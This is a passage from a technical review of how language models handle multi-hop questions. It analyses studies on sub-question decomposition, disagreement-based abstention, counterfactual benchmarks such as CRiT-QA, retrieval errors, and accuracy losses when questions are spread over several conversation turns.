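Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

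H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up

For s = 50%, a model that gets each hop right 80% of the time falls below that level at the fourth hop. A model at 90% falls below it at the seventh, and one at 95% at the fourteenth. A small improvement at each hop therefore makes a large difference on long chains, but not on typical multi-hop questions, which have two or three hops.

The formula also helps interpret the accuracy table. If every MuSiQue question had exactly three hops, GPT-5.1's 46.1% under Incremental prompting would correspond to about 77% accuracy on each hop. A low score on the whole chain can therefore greatly understate how much a model knows.

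Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that knows little about an obscure musician is likely to miss several facts about that person. In the extreme case, a model with 90% accuracy per hop would make all its errors on the same tenth of the questions and complete 90% of the chains, rather than the 73% expected if errors were independent. Finding where a real model falls between these two figures would require a record of each sub-answer.

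The formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself, and Incremental prompting nearly enforces this. Once a wrong name has gone into a placeholder, the model takes it as given in later calls. A model that works through the whole question in one go faces the same hops, but it can go back. If the person it named as the performer of Imagine turns out never to have married, it has a reason to reconsider the name.

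### Why the gains vanish at the frontier

Madhwal and colleagues suggest a "ceiling effect" in which frontier models have internalised the necessary reasoning chains, so an outside plan no longer adds anything. The ceiling would have to be on how much a plan can help, not on accuracy, since GPT-5.1 failed 46% of the MuSiQue questions under Direct prompting.

The experiment's settings allow a simpler explanation. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could break the question up, answer the parts and combine them in hidden thought tokens before its one-line reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do the same, since its thinking can't be switched off, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* guide. Gemini 2.5 Flash also thinks by default, though users can turn this off. The prompt told the models not to show their reasoning, but that doesn't stop them from reasoning. In the study's cost comparison,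 a Direct reply took 199 output tokens (word pieces) on average, far more than a one-line name or date needs.

For these models, then, the study seems to compare the model's own plan with one that people have checked. The near-equal scores under Direct and Assistive prompting suggest that frontier models plan well enough on their own, but they don't show that the models can link the facts without intermediate steps. Llama has no hidden thinking, so its Direct prompting is much closer to latent answering. Part of the contrast between Llama and GPT-5.1 may therefore come from thinking rather than scale.

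Testing GPT-5.1 without reasoning would have helped to settle this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 for developers* describes a "no reasoning" mode, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* page lists it as the default. If the model could handle the chains internally, its Direct accuracy should hold up in this mode. If it had relied on hidden steps, that accuracy should fall and the sub-questions should help again.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that such a change could be large. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 29 open-weight models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. The researchers therefore also forced models to answer immediately. The most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial one with reasoning switched off, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought compared with the direct answers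 they had only requested, and 16.0 points compared with the forced answers.

Newer models have come out since Madhwal and colleagues ran their tests, and the missing run is harder to do on some of them. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra does not support the "none" setting, so a tester cannot simply switch its reasoning off. Other researchers have since looked for ways to stop frontier models from writing out their steps.

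Incremental prompting makes these models worse, which a ceiling doesn't explain either. If a plan merely added nothing, accuracy should stay level, as GPT-5.1's does under Assistive prompting, where it stays at 72%. With the same plan, GPT-5.1 drops to 68% under Incremental prompting, so the loss must come from how the model carries out the plan.

The isolated calls are a likely cause of the drop. Under Assistive prompting, the model sees all the sub-questions together, so a later one can clarify what an earlier one means, while under Incremental prompting it sees only the current one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar drop with separate contexts. They also noticed that a model writing its own sub-questions often begins with a general one about the topic and uses the answer later. A gold decomposition that goes straight to the required facts doesn't include that general question.

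Differences between the prompts may also account for some of the loss. The Direct prompt includes a reference date and detailed rules for writing dates and units. The Incremental prompt includes neither, and it limits answers to one to three words where possible, which might lead a model to shorten a list that the next step needs in full. The prompts for the three methods also differ in wording and worked examples, although Madhwal and colleagues write that the methods differ only in how they execute the same plan.

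Even with reasoning on, Direct prompting may not draw on everything a model knows. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports small gains from adding the words "think step-by-step", without any sub-questions. The accuracy of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B rose by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, two sets of closed-book questions.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

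Sub-questions may still be useful for detecting frontier models' errors. Madhwal and colleagues propose a rule called disagreement-based abstention. The tester asks a question directly, asks it again through the sub-questions and compares the final answers. The system replies "I don't know" if the answers differ in meaning and gives the Direct answer otherwise.

The researchers score the rule as a detector of wrong Direct answers. Precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the rule withheld. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. GPT-5.1's Direct and Incremental answers disagreed on about 114 of the MuSiQue questions. The rule withheld the Direct answers to these questions, of which 78 were wrong and 36 were correct, so precision was 68%. The model gave 130 wrong Direct answers in all, so recall was 60% and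 F1 was 0.64.

The comparison includes two simple baselines. One follows the model's answer with "Are you sure?", and the other lets the model say "I don't know" from the start and gives it examples of when to do so. The table gives F1 scores. Its last row shows the score from withholding every answer, calculated from each model's error rate.

| Method | GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | GPT-5.1, CRAG | GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | Llama 3.3 70B, CRAG | Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue |
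|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Disagreement with Assistive | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Disagreement with Incremental | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Withhold everything | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Disagreement clearly works on Bamboogle. On MuSiQue it beats both rivals by a wide margin but hardly does better than refusing to answer every question, because F1 doesn't count the correct answers a system gives. When most answers are wrong, withholding all of them gives perfect recall and high precision, and so a high F1.

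The researchers recognise that F1 depends on the error rate and also report AUROC, on which withholding every answer scores 0.50. For a yes-or-no rule like this one, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers kept. On MuSiQue, disagreement with Incremental withheld 60% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers and kept 76% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. "Are you sure?" scored 0.61. On CRAG, "Are you sure?" did better, scoring 0.74 against 0.65 for disagreement. The two methods catch partly different errors. Withholding an answer when either "Are you sure?" or disagreement with Assistive raised a doubt increased GPT-5.1's F1 on CRAG to 0.75.

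Madhwal and colleagues argue that disagreement between the Direct and decomposed answers is a more reliable sign of a wrong answer in larger models. They divide the number of correct Direct answers that agree with the decomposed answer by the number that don't. With Assistive prompting, this ratio reached about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, but was often close to 1 for the smallest models. However, a strong model's two answers usually agree anyway, which alone raises the ratio.

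A fairer test compares accuracy when the two answers agree with accuracy when they differ. On MuSiQue under Incremental prompting, GPT-5.1's Direct answers were right 69% of the time when the two answers agreed and 32% when they differed. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 51% and 14%. The gap is 37 points in both models, so by this comparison agreement separates right answers from wrong ones about equally well in each, even though the researchers' ratio is 3.2 for GPT-5.1 and only 1.5 for Llama.

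#### Is a second route better than a second try?

Another way to detect doubtful answers is to ask the same question several times, a method called self-consistency. The researchers collected seven Direct answers to each question and withheld the answer unless at least four matched. This caught very few errors. On MuSiQue, it caught 5% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, while disagreement between the Direct and Assistive answers caught 59%.

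This result complicates the researchers' explanation for their rule, which is that knowledge is stable and invented answers vary at random. Many wrong answers evidently don't vary much when the model tries again, but change when it reaches the answer by another route.

But four out of seven is a lenient standard. In a further test on Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue, the researchers tried every threshold and kept the one with the best F1, which was always six or seven. Disagreement with Assistive still did better for Llama 3.3 70B, with an F1 of 0.89 against 0.67. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only frontier model in this test, self-consistency did better, with 0.67 against 0.61. Choosing the threshold on the same questions gave self-consistency an advantage, but the result still weakens the case for using sub-questions to detect errors in the strongest models.

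Disagreement cannot catch an error that the model repeats under both Direct and Incremental prompting. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer both times to about 52 questions, or 40% of its Direct errors. When the rule withholds an answer, it also doesn't identify the cause. GPT-5.1's 114 disagreements include questions it got right only with Incremental prompting, questions it got right only with Direct prompting, and questions to which it gave two different wrong answers.

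The rule also needs a decomposition for every new question, and nobody will check those by hand in everyday use. When Qwen2.5 72B wrote them, the researchers judged 103 of 120 valid, so for about one question in seven the rule would compare the Direct answer with one based on a faulty decomposition. The method used nearly six times as many tokens as a single Direct answer, slightly fewer than self-consistency with seven samples.

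## Testing the plan apart from the facts: Divide-or-Conquer and CRiT-QA

Madhwal and colleagues held the plan fixed by giving every model the same gold decomposition. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the plan while keeping the answering model the same. It splits the work between two models. The decomposer reads the question and writes up to three sub-questions. The solver answers them in order and then answers the original question.

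The strong model was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the weak one was Vicuna-13B, an open model. Both are now several generations old. The questions came from GSM8K, Bamboogle and DROP. DROP's questions are about a supplied passage and often require counting or adding. The decomposer writes its whole list before it sees any answers, so it can't adjust the plan as it could in a dialogue. This didn't reduce accuracy in these tests. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote each sub-question after seeing the previous answer, its score fell from 54.4% to 53.6% on Bamboogle, a difference of one question, and by about two points on GSM8K.

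Wu and colleagues then used distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. They trained Vicuna on GPT-3.5's sub-questions to make a better decomposer and, separately, on GPT-3.5's answers to make a better solver. The table gives F1 for DROP and accuracy (%) for the other two datasets.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
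| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Distillation preserved planning ability much better than solving ability. GPT-3.5 did about as well with the distilled decomposer's sub-questions as with its own. The distilled solver improved a great deal on GSM8K but stayed 16 points behind GPT-3.5. It got worse on DROP and barely changed on Bamboogle.

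However, the decomposer had much less lost performance to recover. Using untrained Vicuna as the decomposer lowered scores by only 2 to 9 points, compared with 22 to 37 when it was the solver. On Bamboogle, switching decomposers lost seven questions, and distillation recovered four of them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the Bamboogle test with Mistral-7B, another small model, GPT-3.5 scored higher with the untrained model's plans (56.8%) than with its own (54.4%), so there was no loss to recover.

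### Does stored knowledge explain the difference?

Wu and colleagues suggest that solving requires a lot of world knowledge, which a small model can't absorb from a limited number of examples. They argue that decomposition is more abstract, so a few examples may be enough to teach it.

Only Bamboogle tests this directly, because it is the only closed-book set of the three. Its results fit the explanation fairly well, though it has just 125 questions. Imitating GPT-3.5's answers did not help Vicuna, and training on the correct final answers raised its score only to 40.8%, well below GPT-3.5.

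The other two sets fit less well. Both supply the facts in the prompt, so a small solver has little to recall, yet the distilled solver lost 8 points on DROP. Wu and colleagues' second explanation, that the solver sometimes gives the answer to a sub-question as its final answer, suits this result better. They tried training without the answers to the sub-questions, which seems to have helped on DROP but hurt more on GSM8K.

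Missing knowledge doesn't explain the transfer results either. Wu and colleagues trained solvers on one dataset, this time with correct final answers, and tested them on another. The solver trained on GSM8K scored 8.0 on DROP, compared with 21.3 for untrained Vicuna, and the one trained on DROP scored 11.3 on GSM8K, compared with 28.1. The prompts contained the necessary facts, so the narrow training probably damaged more general abilities. The decomposer transferred without such damage, but its gains were small. Compared with using untrained Vicuna's plans, using plans from the decomposer trained on GSM8K raised scores on DROP by 4 points, and using plans from the one trained on DROP raised scores on GSM8K by 0.2 points.

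"Solving" in this experiment therefore covers recall, reading and arithmetic, and most of the evidence concerns the last two.

The plans were also weaker than gold decompositions. For "When was the longest bridge in the world opened?", GPT-3.5 first asked for the name of the bridge and then repeated the original question. Poor plans like this may be why Vicuna did no better on Bamboogle with GPT-3.5's sub-questions (32.8%) than without any (33.6%). In contrast, the small models that Madhwal and colleagues tested gained at least 20 points on Bamboogle from checked sub-questions, although the models and prompts also differed between the two studies.

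The source of the plan mattered less with a stronger solver. GPT-4 scored between 88.5% and 91.5% on GSM8K whether the sub-questions came from GPT-3.5, untrained Vicuna or distilled Vicuna. On DROP, it did slightly better with untrained Vicuna's plans than with GPT-3.5's.

### CRiT-QA: all the facts in the prompt, and all of them false

Supplying the facts in the prompt doesn't stop a model from using its memory. A tester can make memory useless by changing the facts. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, did this to questions from MuSiQue, using a language model for each step:

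1. Turn the question's existing sub-questions and answers into a chain of triplets.
2. Replace every answer in the chain with an invented one, but keep the relations and the entities named in the question.
3. Rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match the invented chain.
4. Add as many distractor chains as the question has hops, each leaving the correct chain at a different hop, and write paragraphs to support them.

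For the Imagine question, the new paragraphs might say that Daniel Orr performed the song and married Lena Voss. One distractor chain could start with the song's producer, and another could go from Orr to his manager. The distractor chains lead to entities of the same type as the correct ones, so a model can't just pick the only person mentioned.

Yun and colleagues give an example of that shortcut. They asked a model which county contains the birthplace of Mark Dismore and gave it a paragraph saying that Greenfield is the seat of Hancock County. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when they asked where Dismore was born, it said the question was unanswerable. This is the odd case from the four-way table, where the model answers the whole question correctly but gets a sub-question wrong.

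All ten models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored lower on CRiT-QA than on the three standard sets. For five of these models, the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Model | CRiT-QA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.3 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 47.7 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
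| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.3 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 16.9 | 24.7 | 35.1 | 38.5 |

MuSiQue is the fairest comparison because CRiT-QA uses its questions. Across the ten models, the drop from MuSiQue was between 7 and 18 points.

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately for two models. Replacing the true paragraphs with counterfactual ones lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 59.1% to 50.9% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 35.0% to 24.8%. Adding the distractors lowered Qwen's score further, to 19.3%. For Gemini with distractors, they report 47.7% in this test but 44.3% in the main results. The lower figure is probably right, since Gemini scored 44.9% on two-hop questions, 45.1% on three-hop and 40.7% on four-hop, which can't average to 47.7%. The distractors would then have lowered Gemini's score by about 6.6 points, not 3.1.

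Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. But those facts may also have helped the models answer the original questions, so part of the drop may be the loss of that help. Faulty questions could also account for some of it, because a language model wrote the new paragraphs and Yun and colleagues don't report that anyone checked them.

Gemini's scores by number of hops make this last possibility more plausible. If its errors at each hop were independent, a score of 45% on two-hop questions would imply 67% accuracy at each hop and only 20% on four-hop questions. It scored 41% on those, even though they have twice as many distractor chains. Much of its failure therefore seems to have little to do with chain length. Faulty paragraphs could cause such failures, and so could exact matching, which rejects right answers that are worded differently.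 The smaller models' scores did fall sharply with length, with LLaMA-3 dropping from 20.9% on two-hop questions to 7.4% on four-hop questions.

CRiT-QA largely rules out missing knowledge as a cause of failure, but it doesn't show which other cause is responsible. Yun and colleagues scored only the whole questions, so a wrong answer may come from a bad plan, a misread paragraph or a failure to link two facts. MuSiQue already supplies the sub-questions, so a tester could ask the model each one separately, with the same paragraphs, to find out which hops it gets right.

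### Missing, extra and wrong hops

The written reasoning of a model gives a more direct view of its plan. Yadav and colleagues, who supplied all the documents, counted one hop for each different document a model drew on and compared the total with the number required. They sorted each response into one of seven categories:

| Number of hops | Categories |
|---|---|
| As many as required | All correct; some wrong |
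| Too few | All correct as far as they go; some wrong |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops after the chain is complete; irrelevant hops before or during it |
| Any number | Question misread from the start |

Results varied widely by type of question. The six models followed a fully correct chain 94–100% of the time on questions such as whether the directors of two named films came from the same country, and 50–68% of the time on simple comparisons. The hardest questions used a relation that the model had to break into steps itself. For example, "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" requires finding a child and then that child's child. On these questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 10% right and misread 30%. The best two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, got 50–55% right.

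Models had more trouble with longer chains. An 8-billion-parameter Llama followed a fully correct chain on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, the small Qwen model put irrelevant hops before or among the required ones in 73% of its responses, and Claude did so in 45%. The four-hop percentages match one, eight and five out of eleven, so they probably come from only eleven questions.

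Irrelevant hops early in the chain were associated with wrong answers more often than irrelevant hops at the end. Yadav and colleagues treat overthinking, their term for repetitive or needless reasoning, as a cause of failure. But a hard question could cause both the overthinking and the wrong answer.

A training experiment gives some evidence that better plans help. *D²Plan* (Luo, Wu and Feng, 2026) rewarded a small search model for planning as many sub-questions as the question has hops. In a sample of 600 questions, the number of plans with redundant sub-questions fell from 25 to 5. Accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 4.7 points for two-hop questions and by about one point for longer ones. Getting the right number of sub-questions can't be the whole reason. On three-hop questions, the rewarded model planned 2.70 sub-questions on average, while the model without the reward planned 2.98, which is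 closer to three, but was less accurate.

### Evidence never found and evidence misused

When a model can search for documents, a fact that the search never finds is the equivalent of a knowledge gap. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) separated such gaps from failures to use the facts. They tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. The models averaged 37.2% closed-book and 69.1% when they received all the correct paragraphs at once. The average rose to 80.9% when each model searched up to five times, wrote a partial answer after each search and used it to choose the next query. This process resembles a sub-question dialogue with a search engine.

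Searching beat having all the right paragraphs from the start, mostly because the models wrote out their steps when they searched. GPT-4o, for example, wrote only about ten tokens per answer when it had the correct paragraphs, so it was answering without writing out its reasoning. When Astaraki and colleagues asked it to reason step by step over the same paragraphs, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, compared with 82.0% when it searched. In all three models tested this way, written reasoning closed roughly four-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap may come from receiving the evidence in stages.

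On the questions each model had failed closed-book, accuracy was 77.9% when the searches found evidence for every hop and 49.2% when they missed at least one. Missing evidence clearly matters, but the models still answered about half of the questions with a missed hop correctly, perhaps because they already knew the missing fact.

Most wrong answers were not due to missing evidence. In 87.3% of them, the correct answer had appeared in the retrieved text. The text might contain the final answer but not the facts leading to it, so Astaraki and colleagues also counted only the cases where the searches had found every hop. These still made up 58.6% of the errors.

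They call all of these composition failures, but some may be planning failures, since a model might follow the wrong chain through the right documents. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs where the model kept searching within a chemically similar but wrong family of compounds, against 84.8% in the others. When models stopped before they had enough evidence, they were right 61.5% of the time. Continuing to search after finding enough did little harm (73.2%, against 74.2% for runs that stopped at the right time). Extra steps therefore seem less damaging here than in the responses that Yadav and colleagues studied, probably because a needless search for more evidence differs from a detour through irrelevant documents.

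Other analyses give different breakdowns of the errors. Luo and colleagues looked for the first error in failed runs of earlier search systems and attributed 29% of failures to a faulty series of queries and 63% to irrelevant evidence. *When RAG Meets Query Planning* (2026) attributes 36% of one system's errors to planning and 19% to combining correct sub-answers wrongly. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), the retrieved text contained the answer to 77.2% of MuSiQue questions, but an 8-billion-parameter model answered only 23.6% correctly. These percentages depend on the system and on each analysis's definition of planning, so they don't give a general rate of planning failure.

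### How separate is planning from recall?

In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested the idea behind *Divide-or-Conquer* again with newer models and a search engine. One model broke up the question, a second searched for the answer to each sub-question, and a third, kept the same throughout, wrote the final answer. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter planner with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the share of exactly matching answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. With the large planner in place, making the same replacement in the searcher added only 2.6 percentage points. A specially trained small searcher did as well as the large one.

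This looks like the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found, where results depended mostly on the solver. The difference makes sense if much of what solvers struggle with is recall. Once a search engine supplies the facts, a small model can answer single-hop questions nearly as well as a large one. That supports the knowledge explanation better than the distillation results do.

But the planner's 11 points reflect more than planning, because the planner also reads the answers that come back and chooses the next question, for up to four rounds. A larger planner raised the share of answers judged correct by 7 points even on PopQA, a set of single-hop questions, compared with 15 to 20 points on the four multi-hop sets.

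One of their examples shows a planning error without an answering error. The question asks for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The large planner asked for his father and then for his father's mother. The small one asked for his mother and then for her parents. The searcher answered the small planner's questions correctly, but the final answer was wrong. A tester who checked only the answers to the model's own sub-questions would miss the mistake, but comparing those sub-questions with a gold decomposition would reveal it.

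Planning can therefore fail even when recall is not needed, and training can improve one without the other. When Wu and colleagues used their distilled decomposer as a solver, it scored 17.6% on Bamboogle, compared with 32.8% for untrained Vicuna, although it may have learned to write questions instead of answers. Planning is harder to separate from composition. In the search systems, the model that interprets one answer also chooses the next question, so a poor question may come from weak planning or weak composition. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by having the decomposer finish before the solver began, and in their experiment changing the decomposer made much less difference than changing the solver.

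## What the dialogue format itself costs: questions revealed over several turns

Spreading a task over several turns can by itself lower a model's accuracy, even when the sub-questions are perfectly planned. A tester may then record knowledge gaps for facts the model knows.

The best-known measurements of such a drawback come from a different kind of dialogue. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into small pieces called shards and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. One instruction asks how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time in later turns.

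Across 15 models and six generation tasks, such as writing Python functions, database queries and summaries, scores fell by 39% on average. The researchers ran each conversation ten times, which let them measure aptitude, a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile), separately from unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could mostly still do the task on a good run, but good runs became much rarer. Newer models do only slightly better, with an average drop of 33% when Laban's team retested with models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

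Models often guess before they have all the information and then build on the guess. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first tried to answer during the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Huang and colleagues saw this in sharded maths problems, where a detail the model invented in an early turn could persist for several more turns and lead to a wrong final answer.

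Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of this drop. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate their own single-turn behaviour when the information arrives in pieces. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance, without help from a stronger model. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also reduced the drop by adding a component that rewrites the user's scattered messages as one explicit instruction.

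### Turning a multi-hop question into clues

None of these six tasks consists of multi-hop questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, by Pranav Handa and Ariful Azad, uses 750 of them, with 150 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and each of the two-, three- and four-hop parts of MuSiQue. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into units of information and rephrased each unit as a clue a user might give. The researchers then reviewed every set of clues by hand, edited those that broke their rules and removed questions with factual errors.

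Two of the rules leave the reasoning to the model. A clue may not name the final answer or a bridge entity, and it may not ask a sub-question. Their example is a question about a 2012 film whose creator voices Glenn Quagmire, a cartoon character. The rules forbid "who voices Glenn Quagmire?" but allow "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". Both contain the same relation, but the second leaves the model to work out that it should identify the voice actor first. Clues must also keep the question's wording, including any ambiguity, and may not add or drop information.

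The table shows the clues for a three-hop MuSiQue question about when alcohol sales start in the largest state of the region that contains Gilead, the country in *The Handmaid's Tale*. The right-hand column, which is not from the study, presents the same question as a dialogue of sub-questions.

| Turn | Sharded dialogue | Sub-question dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm trying to find out what time alcohol sales begin somewhere" | In which region is Gilead in *The Handmaid's Tale*? |
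| 2 | "that place is the largest state of a certain region" | What is the largest state in New England? |
| 3 | "and that region is where the fictional Gilead is located" | When do alcohol sales start in Maine? |
| 4 | "that fictional Gilead is in The Handmaid's Tale" | |

The sub-question dialogue starts from the entity that the question names, so the model can resolve one hop per turn. The sharded dialogue starts from what the user wants to know and doesn't mention Gilead until the third turn. Until then the model has nothing to look up, and afterwards it has to make all three hops at once, so the sharded version is still a multi-hop question.

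### Five ways to deliver the same information

Handa and Azad took five conditions from Laban and colleagues.

| Condition | What the user sends |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original question in one message |
| CONCAT | All the clues as a list in one message |
| SHARDED | One clue per message |
| RECAP | The same as SHARDED, then a last message repeating every clue |
| SNOWBALL | One new clue per message, along with all the earlier ones |

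CONCAT makes it possible to split the total loss into two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

FULL and CONCAT both use a single message, so the difference between them shows how much rewording the question as clues lowers performance. Any drop from CONCAT to SHARDED comes from spreading the same clues over several turns. Any improvement from SHARDED to RECAP or SNOWBALL shows how much of that loss repeating the clues can recover.

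The measured drop in performance from spreading a question over several turns is probably too small, because the scoring favours SHARDED. In SHARDED, a model can try to answer after every clue and the researchers count its best attempt, whereas in FULL and CONCAT it gets only one attempt.

### Closed-book, larger models lose more to the turns

Handa and Azad ran ten models closed-book, five times per question. Average F1 was 0.230 with FULL, 0.205 with CONCAT and 0.190 with SHARDED, a relative loss of 17% from FULL to SHARDED. Rewording therefore accounts for 0.025 of the 0.040 lost, and spreading the question over several turns accounts for the other 0.015.

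Larger and smaller models differ in ways these averages don't show, so the table groups the published results for individual models by size. The larger models are the largest tested from each series: GPT-5.6 Luna, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3 32B.

| Closed-book F1 (0–100) | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Lost to rewording | Lost to turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five larger models | 29.4 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
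| Five smaller models | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| All ten | 23.0 | 20.5 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

For the larger models, spreading the question over several turns lowered performance twice as much as rewording it did. The smaller models did worse only because of the rewording, and they scored slightly higher with SHARDED than with CONCAT, perhaps because SHARDED gave them more attempts.

CONCAT also checks whether the clues still contain everything in the original question. Handa and Azad required CONCAT scores to reach at least 80% of the FULL score, and all five question sets passed. The larger models reached 94.3% of their FULL score, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 67% and Qwen3 8B 78%. Because the larger models did well with the same clues, the information was probably intact and the small models were probably more sensitive to the wording.

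Reasoning before each reply didn't prevent the drop in score from spreading a question over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model the researchers allowed to reason this way, scored highest in all three conditions but lost 5.7 points between CONCAT and SHARDED, more than any other model.

Some of the loss may come from how F1 scores differently worded answers. Across three models, the closed-book loss from FULL to SHARDED was 5.1 points by F1, but 3.4 points when GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct.

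The closed-book results also differ from those of Laban and colleagues. Unreliability hardly changed (16.5 points with FULL and 16.3 with SHARDED), while aptitude fell from 31.7 to 27.7, so the best and worst runs both dropped by about four points. If the loss had come from occasional bad runs, a tester could detect it by repeating the dialogue, because the right answer would sometimes appear. But even the better runs got worse, so some of the questions the model fails because of the format would look just like questions whose facts it doesn't know.

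### With documents, the wording of the search matters most

Handa and Azad also tested the models with seven retrieval methods, which search a collection of documents at every turn and give the model what they find. With these, unreliability did rise sharply, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, which is the 47% increase reported in the paper's abstract. Scores fell by only 1.9 points in the best runs and by 8.2 in the worst.

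Average F1 fell by 5.1 points (11.7%) when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points (16.3%) when it used only the latest message. HippoRAG2, the strongest method with FULL, had the largest drop in both cases.

When the search used all the messages, the rewording lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across the seven methods, and spreading the clues over turns raised them by 0.6. Each turn starts a new search, which gives the system another chance to find what it missed. This gain was largest for BM25, a keyword search, which lost 11.7 points from the rewording and regained 5.2 from the turns. HippoRAG, which uses a language model to pick out the names in the query before searching, lost 1.4 points from the rewording and another 3.4 from the turns.

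Models scored lower on SHARDED questions even when they found all the evidence. In 54,876 pairs of runs, they retrieved every supporting passage for both the FULL and SHARDED versions of a question, but scored 73.7 on FULL and 62.1 on SHARDED. The loss ranged from 4 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19 for Qwen3 14B. Handa and Azad conclude that the models fail to combine evidence that arrives in separate turns. Part of the loss could also come from the set-up, which doesn't give the model passages from earlier searches. At each turn it receives only the conversation so far and the passages from the current search, so it could have seen all the evidence without having all of it available when it answered.

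### How much repetition repairs

When only the latest message was used as the search query, repeating the earlier clues helped most with retrieval methods that first extract names or keywords. For HippoRAG and two other methods of this kind, RECAP recovered 92–123% of the loss and SNOWBALL recovered 94–117%. For the four methods that search with the user's wording directly, RECAP recovered only 7–39%. SNOWBALL recovered 38–49% for three of those four but made the other, BM25, worse. RECAP's extra attempt may help explain its recoveries above 100%.

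Handa and Azad didn't test either repair closed-book, so the closest evidence comes from the earlier study, which used no retrieval. The table shows its average scores on four tasks (programming, databases, function calls and maths).

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

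RECAP repaired about half of the loss for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, while SNOWBALL repaired 18% and 31%, respectively. RECAP's figures may overstate the benefit of repeating the clues, because its last message also told the model that its previous answers were wrong, according to the conference version of the study, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

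GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with RECAP than with CONCAT, even though RECAP ends with the same clues in a single message and the model has already had several attempts by then. The most likely reason is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Testers therefore can't assume that ending a dialogue with a summary undoes the effects of the earlier turns.

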